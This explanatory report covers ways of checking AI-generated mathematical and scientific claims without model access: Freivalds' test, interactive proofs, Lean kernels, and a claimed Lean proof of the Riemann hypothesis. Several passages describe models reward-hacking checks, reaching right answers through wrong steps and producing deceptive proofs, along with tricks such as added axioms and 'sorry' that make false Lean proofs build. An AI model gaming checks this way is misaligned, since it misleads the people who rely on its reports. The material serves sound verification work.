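# Checking AI-generated scientific claims from their outputs alone

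## What it means to check a claim without the model

Output-only checking means judging an AI-generated scientific claim without running or inspecting the model. The checker relies on what the developer published, plus any computing and experiments the checker can add. It matters because many of the strongest models are closed. Their developers withhold the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and outsiders cannot freely query the models. Results also arrive in large batches. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public repository. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that this is more than human referees can read in any reasonable time.

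Suppose a closed model gives the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and estimates a 12% probability that a new drug will harm the liver.

A reader can check the factors on a laptop, which takes a fraction of a second to multiply the two numbers and compare the product with the original. A standard test soon confirms that each factor is prime. In a case small enough to do by hand, the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, which are tedious to find but easy to confirm. This difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it is called the verification asymmetry. Checking the protein requires a laboratory. Someone has to make the molecule, purify it and determine its structure, for instance by growing a crystal and recording how it scatters X-rays, and then compare the measured positions of the atoms with the predicted ones. The work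 can take months, and it yields a degree of agreement rather than a yes or no. The 12% forecast is even harder to check. It allows for the drug either damaging livers or not, so a single outcome cannot show that 12% was right and 30% wrong.

### Claims about the world, the process and the model

All three outputs are claims about the world, in a broad sense that includes mathematics. Whether they are true or well founded doesn't depend on who produced them. Announcements of AI results usually mix such claims with claims about how a result was produced ("no human draft was used", "the model made one attempt") and claims about the model itself ("it is right 90% of the time").

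OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It reports that an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a fluid can start at rest, be pushed only by a smooth force, and still reach unbounded speeds within a finite time. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check. The journalist Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the proof's Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

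According to the same announcement, a group of roughly 10,000 agents, which are instances of the model working with tools, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17. OpenAI also states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had solved a related problem. Howlett reports that Buckmaster had alleged that the company took up the proof after learning of the pair's method. OpenAI denies that their work influenced it, but says that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Checking every line of the Lean file would not help settle any of this, because the file would be equally valid under either account.

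In competitions too, graders can check a model's answers without access to the model, but they can't tell from the answers alone how it produced them. In July 2025 a closed Gemini model earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students (Google DeepMind, 2025). The graders needed only the written proofs. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, nonetheless said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods" of AI entrants, including the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, which quotes him, also describes a common strategy called best-of-n, in which a model writes many solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. The submitted proof may read exactly like a first attempt.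 *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* mentions that the developers had apparently not posted their prompts, and that some people who tried the problems on the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had added remarks such as "Let's proceed by induction". Such a remark gives the model part of the solution, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished proof where the idea came from.

Claims about a model, such as its success rate, are hard to check from its outputs alone. Suppose a laboratory publishes 90 correct theorems. Its model's success rate is 90% if it was set 100 problems but 0.9% if it was set 10,000, and the published theorems could be the same in both cases. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned against inferring success rates from announced solutions because failures are rarely reported, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Eigner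 and colleagues relay the repository's own figure that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean versions. This figure is not a success rate, because a result without a Lean version may well be correct and a problem the model failed to solve may have left no manuscript to count.

If a result is judged separately from how it was produced, doubts about its origin need not count against it. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, where someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, where others establish whether it holds. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies this distinction to neural networks and argues that a model nobody understands can still lead scientists to justified findings. This is plainly right for a factorisation, which anyone can check by multiplying the factors. The distinction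 is harder to apply to a data analysis, because the number of attempts is part of the process but also bears on whether the finding is true. An analyst who tried twenty comparisons and published the one striking result has shown much less than an analyst who planned only that comparison, even if their published reports are identical.

### Four levels of access

How far a checker can get depends on what the developer hands over. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

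- the output alone, meaning the published proof, structure, number or text and the claim that goes with it;
- the output with its process record, meaning the code, data, prompts, logs and count of attempts behind it;
- the right to query the model, so that checkers can put their own questions and collect the answers;
- the weights, with which checkers can run the model themselves, alter it and examine its internal activity.

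Output-only checking covers both the bare output and the output with its record, since neither requires access to the model. At every level, checkers may use any computers, laboratories, data and other AI models they have. A chemist who follows a published recipe and analyses the product is still doing output-only checking, although the work may take weeks and require expensive equipment.

Writers on AI auditing classify access in different ways, and their terms can mislead here. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" for being able to query a system and "white-box" for full access to its internals, with degrees of grey-box access in between. They put code, documentation, training data and methodology in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026),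 a scheme for investigating incidents, instead counts a deployed system's prompts, logs and tool traces as grey-box access when the investigator lacks the weights. The two schemes can therefore classify the same log differently.

The separate category in Casper and colleagues' scheme matters in practice because, in their comparison of techniques, white-box access alone does not permit an evaluation of the developer's methods or data. Of the four levels, then, a higher one does not always include those below it. A checker could have the weights without knowing how many attempts preceded a published proof, which a reader could learn from an honest log.

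Auditors generally require more than the output alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least the right to query the system, because only then can they gather concrete evidence about that particular system. This argument is persuasive for claims about the model, but it has little force for the 600-digit number, where it doesn't matter which system produced the answer.

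*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations based on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes what a process record should contain. It objects to the use of closed models for advanced problems, but accepts that laboratories are using them. For each result, it recommends that a laboratory publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out), the time taken and the estimated cost. A laboratory that releases many results together should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve. The number of failures lets readers work out how many problems were attempted, which they could not do for the imaginary laboratory with 90 theorems.

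*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a more technical record, a log that stores, for every call to a model, the model's identity, its settings and cryptographic hashes of the prompt, the response and the input files. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and almost any change to the text changes it. A reader who later receives the prompt can confirm that it matches the logged one, and until then the prompt stays private. The hashes do not show whether the log is complete, because a laboratory that ran its model fifty times and logged one run would still publish a valid hash.

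So a process record is partly evidence and partly testimony, and a careful reader will want to know which parts are which. Often there is little to read. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a survey of "AI scientist" systems, which carry out research projects with little human help, and the survey's finding is that released systems seldom expose the random seeds, traces and intermediate outputs that a check would require. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices; with the same seed, a rerun can make the same ones.)

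### What "verified" can mean

People say "verified" of theorems, molecules, spreadsheets and forecasts, and they do not mean the same thing each time.

A claim is proved when it follows from accepted starting points by steps that allow no exceptions. The factorisation and the Navier–Stokes theorem are both claims of this kind. For the factorisation, multiplying the factors and applying a conclusive primality test to each is a complete proof. A claim is measured when an experimental result matches it to within the experiment's error. The protein structure can be measured but not proved, because another sample or a more precise instrument might still give a result that contradicts it.

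"Reproduced" needs more care because scientists use it in at least two senses. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It uses "replicability" for obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each collect their own data. Rerunning a published analysis shows that the arithmetic is as described, but not that the data were sound or the analysis suitable. Eigner and colleagues make the same point about two statistics packages that agree on a result. Reproducing an analysis requires the process record, or at least its code and data, while replicating a finding may require only a clear description of the method and the means to repeat the study.

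The weakest sense is "not yet refuted", which means that people have looked for an error or a counterexample and have not found one. How much this supports the claim depends on how hard they looked and whether they could have found one. Euler's formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The 12% forecast also starts out unrefuted, but no single observation could refute it.

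Different tools can support different conclusions about the same claim. Eigner and colleagues tested three mathematical programs on the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37 to two decimal places. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Wolfram Language and Lean both proved the statement. MATLAB found the only point where the curve levels off, at x = 1, and computed the right value there, but could not establish that the curve never rises higher elsewhere, so the researchers recorded its result as inconclusive. To match their wording to the evidence, they use "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate (a concrete object that a program can check in exact arithmetic), "checked on examples" for tests of particular cases and "numerically supported" for approximate computation. They never call a statistical result a proof. The rest of this report likewise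 uses "proved", "measured", "reproduced" and "not yet refuted" as distinct terms.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that a theorem counts as believed only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their working culture. They regard OpenAI's October release as pollution of that process. This is a serious objection about what a proof is for. A machine-checked theorem is still proved in the logical sense, but the objection explains why a mathematician might accept it as true and still feel that the job is unfinished. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) makes a milder version of the point by distinguishing checking that a result is correct from checking that it contributes anything to science.

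Eigner and colleagues roughly rank claims by how well software can check them. Exact claims, such as identities, are mostly well covered. Most results in statistics, simulation and differential equations are partly covered, because the evidence for them is numerical. Empirical claims that need validation against data are not covered. Some claims that software cannot check can still be tested without access to the model. A laboratory can test a proposed molecule, and people can score a model's forecasts over years without examining its internals. Whether the output is enough therefore has to be judged claim by claim, based on what a wrong output would look like to someone who has only the output and how much effort that person would need to notice the error.

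## Why checking can be cheaper than finding

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares cases like this with others where checking is no easier than solving. Some questions require browsing hundreds of websites, but a reader who already has a proposed answer can search for it directly. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Other claims take far longer to check than to make. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to propose and years to assess.

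Wei also counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, since any visitor can tell whether it works, though engineers need years to build it. But visitors can only check the parts they see, and specialists could spend months checking whether the site leaks passwords. The effort a check takes depends on the exact claim, and "the site is safe" is a much stronger claim than "the site works".

Preparation can make checking even easier relative to finding. A marker with an answer key can grade a competition answer at a glance, and a programmer with enough test cases can check a program by running it instead of reading it. Someone has to prepare the key or the tests first, but they can then be reused for every later answer. Research claims benefit less, because nobody could write an answer key for a new theorem without already having the result. People can still list properties that any right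 answer must have, but a wrong answer may have them too.

Wei generalizes from these cases to "verifier's law", which predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its many attempts at a task. A task suits this training when people agree on what a good answer is, a program can score answers in seconds and many at a time, and the scores match quality closely and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But Wei notes that benchmarks with slow or disputed scoring would have struggled to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks of that kind.

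This kind of training pushes a model towards whatever earns the score. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the usual method scores the final response and ignores the steps before it, and that models sometimes reach correct responses through incorrect steps. Confirming a published number therefore does not confirm the derivation printed above it.

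### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, makes the sudoku example precise. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the number of steps needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the answer is "no", no certificate passes the check.

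Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers in a list of sixty 20-digit numbers add up to a given total. A selection that does is a certificate that the answer is yes, and checking it takes at most 59 additions. Without a certificate, a computer that tried every selection would have about a billion billion to check. Cleverer methods examine far fewer, but for the hardest lists, the work required by every known method still grows exponentially as the lists and their numbers get longer.

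If no selection works, the producer of that answer has no single selection to point to. Sometimes a short reason exists, for example when all the numbers are even and the total is odd. Nobody knows how to supply a short reason in every case, and most complexity theorists believe that it cannot be done. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP. The same difference appears in science. One counterexample refutes Euler's prime-generating formula, but a list of successes, however long, does not establish that a formula has no exceptions.

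A mathematical proof can avoid this difficulty. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical exceptions to a pattern that number theorists expect certain functions to follow. The claim covers infinitely many cases, but the proof was eight pages long. According to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green then cut it to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours, although nobody had found a proof in decades. A proof written in a strict formal language is a certificate in the NP sense for the question "is there a proof of at most this length?" A short proof can still leave a good deal for the checker to fill in, and the few hours don't include all of that work. Before anyone shortened this proof, the mathematician Bill Banks wrote a 19-page explanation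 of it.

The P versus NP problem is whether finding an answer is ever harder than checking one, for questions in NP. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that most researchers believe the classes differ, but that nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the Landau–Siegel proof as a strong hint that the classes differ. The hint seems weak, because P versus NP is about how effort grows as problems get larger, and a single proof that people overlooked for decades is compatible with either answer.

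On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a longstanding "warmup" to the main problem. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. P versus NP itself remains open, so the general belief that finding is harder than checking rests on experience and not on a theorem. Much of today's encryption relies on the same belief. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that a solution to P versus NP would endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets, but this applies only if the solution were a fast, practical method,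 and not if it were a proof that P and NP differ.

### Freivalds' test

For some tasks, mathematicians can measure exactly how much less work it takes to check an answer than to find it. Suppose a closed model outputs three tables of numbers (matrices), A, B and C, each with n rows and n columns, with the claim that A times B equals C. A reader could multiply A by B and compare the result with C, but in the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way. The reader picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If the two lists differ, C is wrong.

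Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the published C has 51 instead of 50 as its last entry. With r = (0, 1), B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times r is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the test misses it. Of the four possible lists r of 0s and 1s, (0, 1) and (1, 1) catch the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it.

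A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2, even when several errors can cancel each other out. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, gives an example in which one row of the difference between AB and C is (1, −1). The list (1, 1) misses this because the errors cancel, but (1, 0) catches it. In general, suppose every digit of r is fixed except the one that multiplies a particular wrong entry. Switching that digit from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row by exactly the size of the error, so at most one of the two settings can make the difference zero.

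Repeating the test with fresh random lists halves the bound each time. After 20 rounds, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. Choosing the random numbers differently can achieve as much in a single round. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing a language model's arithmetic, draws the entries of r from a large finite number system instead of from 0 and 1. The chance of missing an error then falls to one divided by the size of that system.

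This property is called soundness. The bound holds for every wrong C, including one designed to deceive, so the reader doesn't need to judge the model that produced it. However, the reader has to choose r after C is fixed, and in a way the producer can't predict, because a producer who knew r in advance could arrange errors that cancel. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded decimals, the two sides rarely agree to the last digit, so the reader has to allow a tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can pass.

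Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, which takes about n² operations (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). Multiplying the matrices by the school method takes about n³. For more than fifty years, no one knew how far a better method could reduce this, and many researchers expected the answer to be almost n². A proof settled the question in November 2026 by showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so the best possible methods need about n^2.25 operations (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI published the result with a Lean version, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports rebuilding that version and confirming it with two separate checking programs.

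For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is only 10 times n², while 20 rounds of Freivalds' test take about 60 times n² multiplications. In practice the checker does much better, because nobody uses the n^2.25 methods. Pass (2026) constructs one explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and calls it "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is enormous. With 10,000 rows, the school method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 6 billion.

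The advantage can vanish for smaller tasks. *Maverick* notes that Freivalds' test takes as much work as the multiplication itself when the claim is only that a matrix times a single list gives another list. The advantage also vanishes if the reader requires certainty. Chen gives a proof that a method that uses no randomness and never errs, working in exact arithmetic on real numbers, needs at least about n^2.25 operations, as many as computing the product. Roughly, a checker that is right about every possible input must respond correctly when A and B change slightly, and those responses contain enough information to reconstruct a matrix product. Chen states that generative AI developed the core of this proof and invites others to verify it. If the proof holds, Freivalds' test is faster only because it accepts a small, known chance of error.

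### Proofs by questioning

A checker who can ask questions can confirm much more. In an interactive proof, an idea introduced in the 1980s, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier challenges it with unpredictable questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this method covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes many claims of the form "there is no exception", for which nobody knows a short certificate.

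In a small example of this questioning, a prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy, over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, add up to 5. The true total is 4. With a hundred variables there would be too many values for the verifier to add up, so the verifier instead asks for a formula in x alone, with the sum over y already done. The correct formula is 4x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. A cheating prover has to send a formula whose values add up to 5, such as 5x. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7, for x, and the prover must defend the value 35 when the true value is 28. To do so, the prover sends a false formula in y, such as 7 + 21y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 35. The verifier picks y = 3, for which this formula gives 70, and computes g(7, 3) directly. The result is 49, so the verifier rejects the claim.

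To confirm that a logical formula has no solution, the prover and the verifier rewrite it as a sum, and the prover tries to show that the sum is zero. If that claim is false, the prover has to keep giving false answers to support it, until the last one concerns a single value that the verifier can compute. In the full protocol, the verifier works with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes a false claim very unlikely to pass by luck.

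The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's questions. A prover who knew the verifier would choose x = 7 could send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 but which gives the true 28 at x = 7, and the later checks would not reveal the error. A published paper or file is fixed before anyone chooses a question, and no prover is there to answer it. Cryptographers can sometimes replace the verifier's choices with numbers computed from the prover's messages, which turns the exchange into a fixed text that anyone can check. The developer has to prepare this text, and its security depends on assumptions about how much computing a cheating prover can do. In either form, the protocol only works for claims about a well-defined computation, so it cannot check the liver forecast.

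Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person questioning a language model whose internals are hidden. They count a question as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. In one of their examples, a conference organiser tests a schedule by checking one requirement at random. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, this check finds the fault with probability 1/200, and the organiser would do better to check all 200. Freivalds' test is much stronger because multiplying by a random list makes one wrong entry show up in half of all possible tests. Most claims have no known transformation that makes an error show up in so many tests.

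### Whether verification is easier in general

Checking is not always easier than producing, though people who know these examples often conclude that it is. John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, traces this intuition to NP, a class of problems defined by having answers that are easy to check. His counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

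Commenters replied that the comparison changes the task halfway through, because the writer may choose any program, including a very simple one, while the checker must deal with every program. One commenter gave a cleaner example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but recognising that the result is a product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it. Checking becomes easy if the producer also sends the two primes.

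When the finder and the checker start from the same program, checking can again be easier than finding. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a program with checking statements that someone else proposes. The two tasks are equivalent if there are finitely many possible statements, because a finder can run the checker on each, but finding is strictly harder if there are infinitely many.

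In effect, several replies to Wentworth advise anyone who asks for a program that halts and receives an obscure one to send it back and ask for a clearer one. Readers of a published output cannot do this, but they can decline to believe it until someone explains it better. This is safe, but they will also turn away true results that nobody has yet made clear.

Another commenter proposed demanding a proof with every answer, so that verifying the answer would mean checking the proof. This is the strongest reply, and it works for the product of two primes because whoever produced the number already has the primes. A model that predicts a protein's shape may have no comparable evidence. It outputs coordinates, and its calculation need not contain an argument that they are right. Demanding a proof of such claims yields either nothing or a plausible explanation written afterwards.

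The thread's longest dispute is about flaws. One commenter argued that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole but easy to confirm a correct report of a particular one, so another AI system can look for holes and people need only check its reports. Someone answered that a list of repaired holes does not show that none remain. This objection is right, and it is the NP difficulty again, because someone can point to a flaw but not to the absence of flaws. The first commenter also asked for examples of flaws that people fail to recognise even after someone points them out, having found none among entries to a contest for deceptive code. Someone replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common.

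Experiments partly support using critics. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but also a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations led people to accept convincing wrong answers. In their own simulations, one model questioned another, and the answers left unrevised were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. Maier adds, in the article on P versus NP, that AI agents built on the same models share blind spots when they review text. Outsiders can still use critics on a closed model's output, preferably critics unrelated to that model. If a critic finds a flaw and someone confirms it, that counts against the output. If a critic finds no flaws, that is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on which flaws the critic would have caught.

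Wentworth is right that checking has no general advantage over finding, but the replies are also right that people can often create one by accepting only outputs that come with evidence. Neither side can offer an easy test for claims that have no known certificate.

### Why a small error rate may be too large

A check that is right 99% of the time sounds good enough. Suppose, though, that a model generates 10,000 candidates for some result, that 10 are correct, and that the check passes every correct one along with 1% of the wrong ones. Of the 9,990 wrong candidates about 100 pass, which gives roughly 110 survivors, and only 9% of them are right. Lower error rates change the picture quickly:

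| Share of wrong candidates that pass | Wrong survivors, on average | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.9% |

Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test belong in the last row. The starting mix matters as much as the check. If half of the 10,000 candidates were correct, the 1% check would leave about 5,050 survivors and 99% of them would be right. A reader who sees only the published survivors usually doesn't know the mix, which is one reason to want the count of attempts. (Data analysts meet the same arithmetic when they test many hypotheses at once.)

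A second 1% check on the surviving candidates would remove all but one of the wrong ones, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two reviewers with the same blind spot would pass the same wrong candidates.

An error rate measured on ordinary mistakes can also mislead. If a model tries many versions and keeps those that pass, or has trained against a similar check, its wrong answers will tend to be ones the check misses. Zhang and colleagues make this point about AI judges, whose good average performance can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit. Soundness addresses this problem because it limits the chance of accepting any wrong answer, including the most deceptive one.

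### Cheaper than what?

Checking a result can take less work than people would have needed to find it without AI, or less work than having an AI generate it. Reading the Landau–Siegel proof takes hours, compared with decades of human search. That difference is enough reason for a number theorist to read the proof instead of looking for another one.

With AI, the time needed to find a result is much closer to the time needed to check it, and may be shorter. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for its October release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Most came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The manuscripts fall into 372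 groups of related results, so at three hours per group the total is roughly 1,100 hours of computing, which machines working in parallel can finish in a day. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after release. If a referee needed only 20 hours for each of the remaining 719, reading them would take about 14,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

Checking these manuscripts by hand may well take more work than generating them with AI, though far less than it would take a person to discover the results. Readers can use the comparison with human discovery to decide whether a result is worth checking, and a field can use the comparison with AI generation to judge whether its checkers can keep up. Faster generation adds to the backlog of unchecked proofs, even though it doesn't make any single proof harder to read. Cornelio and colleagues describe the same bottleneck in the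 natural sciences, where models propose hypotheses faster than experts can assess them.

Checkers can use AI too, to reduce their work, but an AI referee's approval is only as reliable as its record of rejecting wrong proofs. Alternatively, the producer can do more of the work and supply a certificate that a simple program can check. The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is such a certificate.

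## Proofs that a computer can check

A Lean proof can serve as a certificate because it leaves nothing for the checker to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the one most mathematicians use. Its users have built Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, so mathematicians can cite a known result instead of proving it again.

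### From the statement to the kernel's verdict

The author begins with the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language. This proves nothing yet, since Lean lets people write false statements as freely as true ones. (Whether the formal statement matches the theorem announced in prose is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Lean treats a statement as a description of a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that kind. Suppose the theorem is that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A, then a proof of B. A proof of the theorem is therefore a function that takes any such pair and returns its entries in the opposite order. To check the proof, the kernel works out what kind of object the function returns. The first entry of the new pair is the second entry of the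 old one, so it proves B, and the other entry proves A, as the statement requires. If the function returned the entries in their original order, the first would prove A where the statement needs a proof of B, and the kernel would reject the function.

People write long proofs using short instructions called tactics, rather than writing out each elementary step. One tactic might simplify an expression, and another might set up an argument by induction. When Lean compiles the file, the tactics search for the elementary steps and assemble them into a large object called the proof term. The kernel then checks the term against the statement.

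A tactic may contain mistakes or be written to deceive, but this does no harm if the kernel rejects the wrong terms it produces. The kernel's verdict depends only on the term and the statement, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author, the author's tactics or the model that produced them. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, treats this as a design rule: the parts of Lean that build proof terms are untrusted, and soundness cannot depend on them never building a bad one.

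Unlike Freivalds' test, which has a small chance of error, the kernel's check has none built in. But it relies on two assumptions, that Lean's logic contains no contradiction and that the kernel's programmers implemented it correctly. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written by the logician Mario Carneiro, supports the first assumption by citing an earlier proof. That proof shows that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, together with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Set theorists have studied those extra assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. The second assumption, that the kernel is implemented correctly, failed several times in the summer of 2026.

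Lean proofs may use axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. Roughly, they allow an author to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and to treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes. But any author can add more axioms. If someone adds the axiom that 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from that axiom.

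An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof for later by writing "sorry" there. Lean fills the gap with an axiom that stands in for whatever is missing, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly, including this placeholder. A reader who finds any axiom beyond the three standard ones should ask why it is there.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files that all build successfully, although five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A reader can catch two of the tricks, an added axiom and a placeholder for a missing proof, by checking the list of axioms the proof uses. Another file skips the kernel during the build, so the reader has to run the finished proof through a kernel to catch it.

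*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This is a sensible default for output from a model whose training may have rewarded anything that passed a check. For such proofs, the manual recommends a program called comparator. The reader supplies a short "challenge" file that states the theorem without a proof. Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and has one or more kernels recheck the proof.

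### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The largest test of this machinery so far came in November 2026 and involved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function's inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and its zeros are the inputs at which it equals 0. The hypothesis is that every zero other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. It implies the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

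In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on the problem by an unreleased version of Claude. The attempt failed but improved a bound on the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, released a proof found with Claude. He released it as Lean code, without a paper that a mathematician could read.

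Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the proof consists of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The accompanying four-page note described the mathematics only in fragments, and Alpöge wrote in it that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which many people believed existed until Alpöge explained that it was a joke (自由時報, *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*, 2026).

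The final theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Four other theorems include the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

Checking began within hours. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results for the day of the release:

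| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | no errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | accepted all | about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | accepted | 19:05 |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | accepted | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison of statements | all five theorems match | 21:19 |
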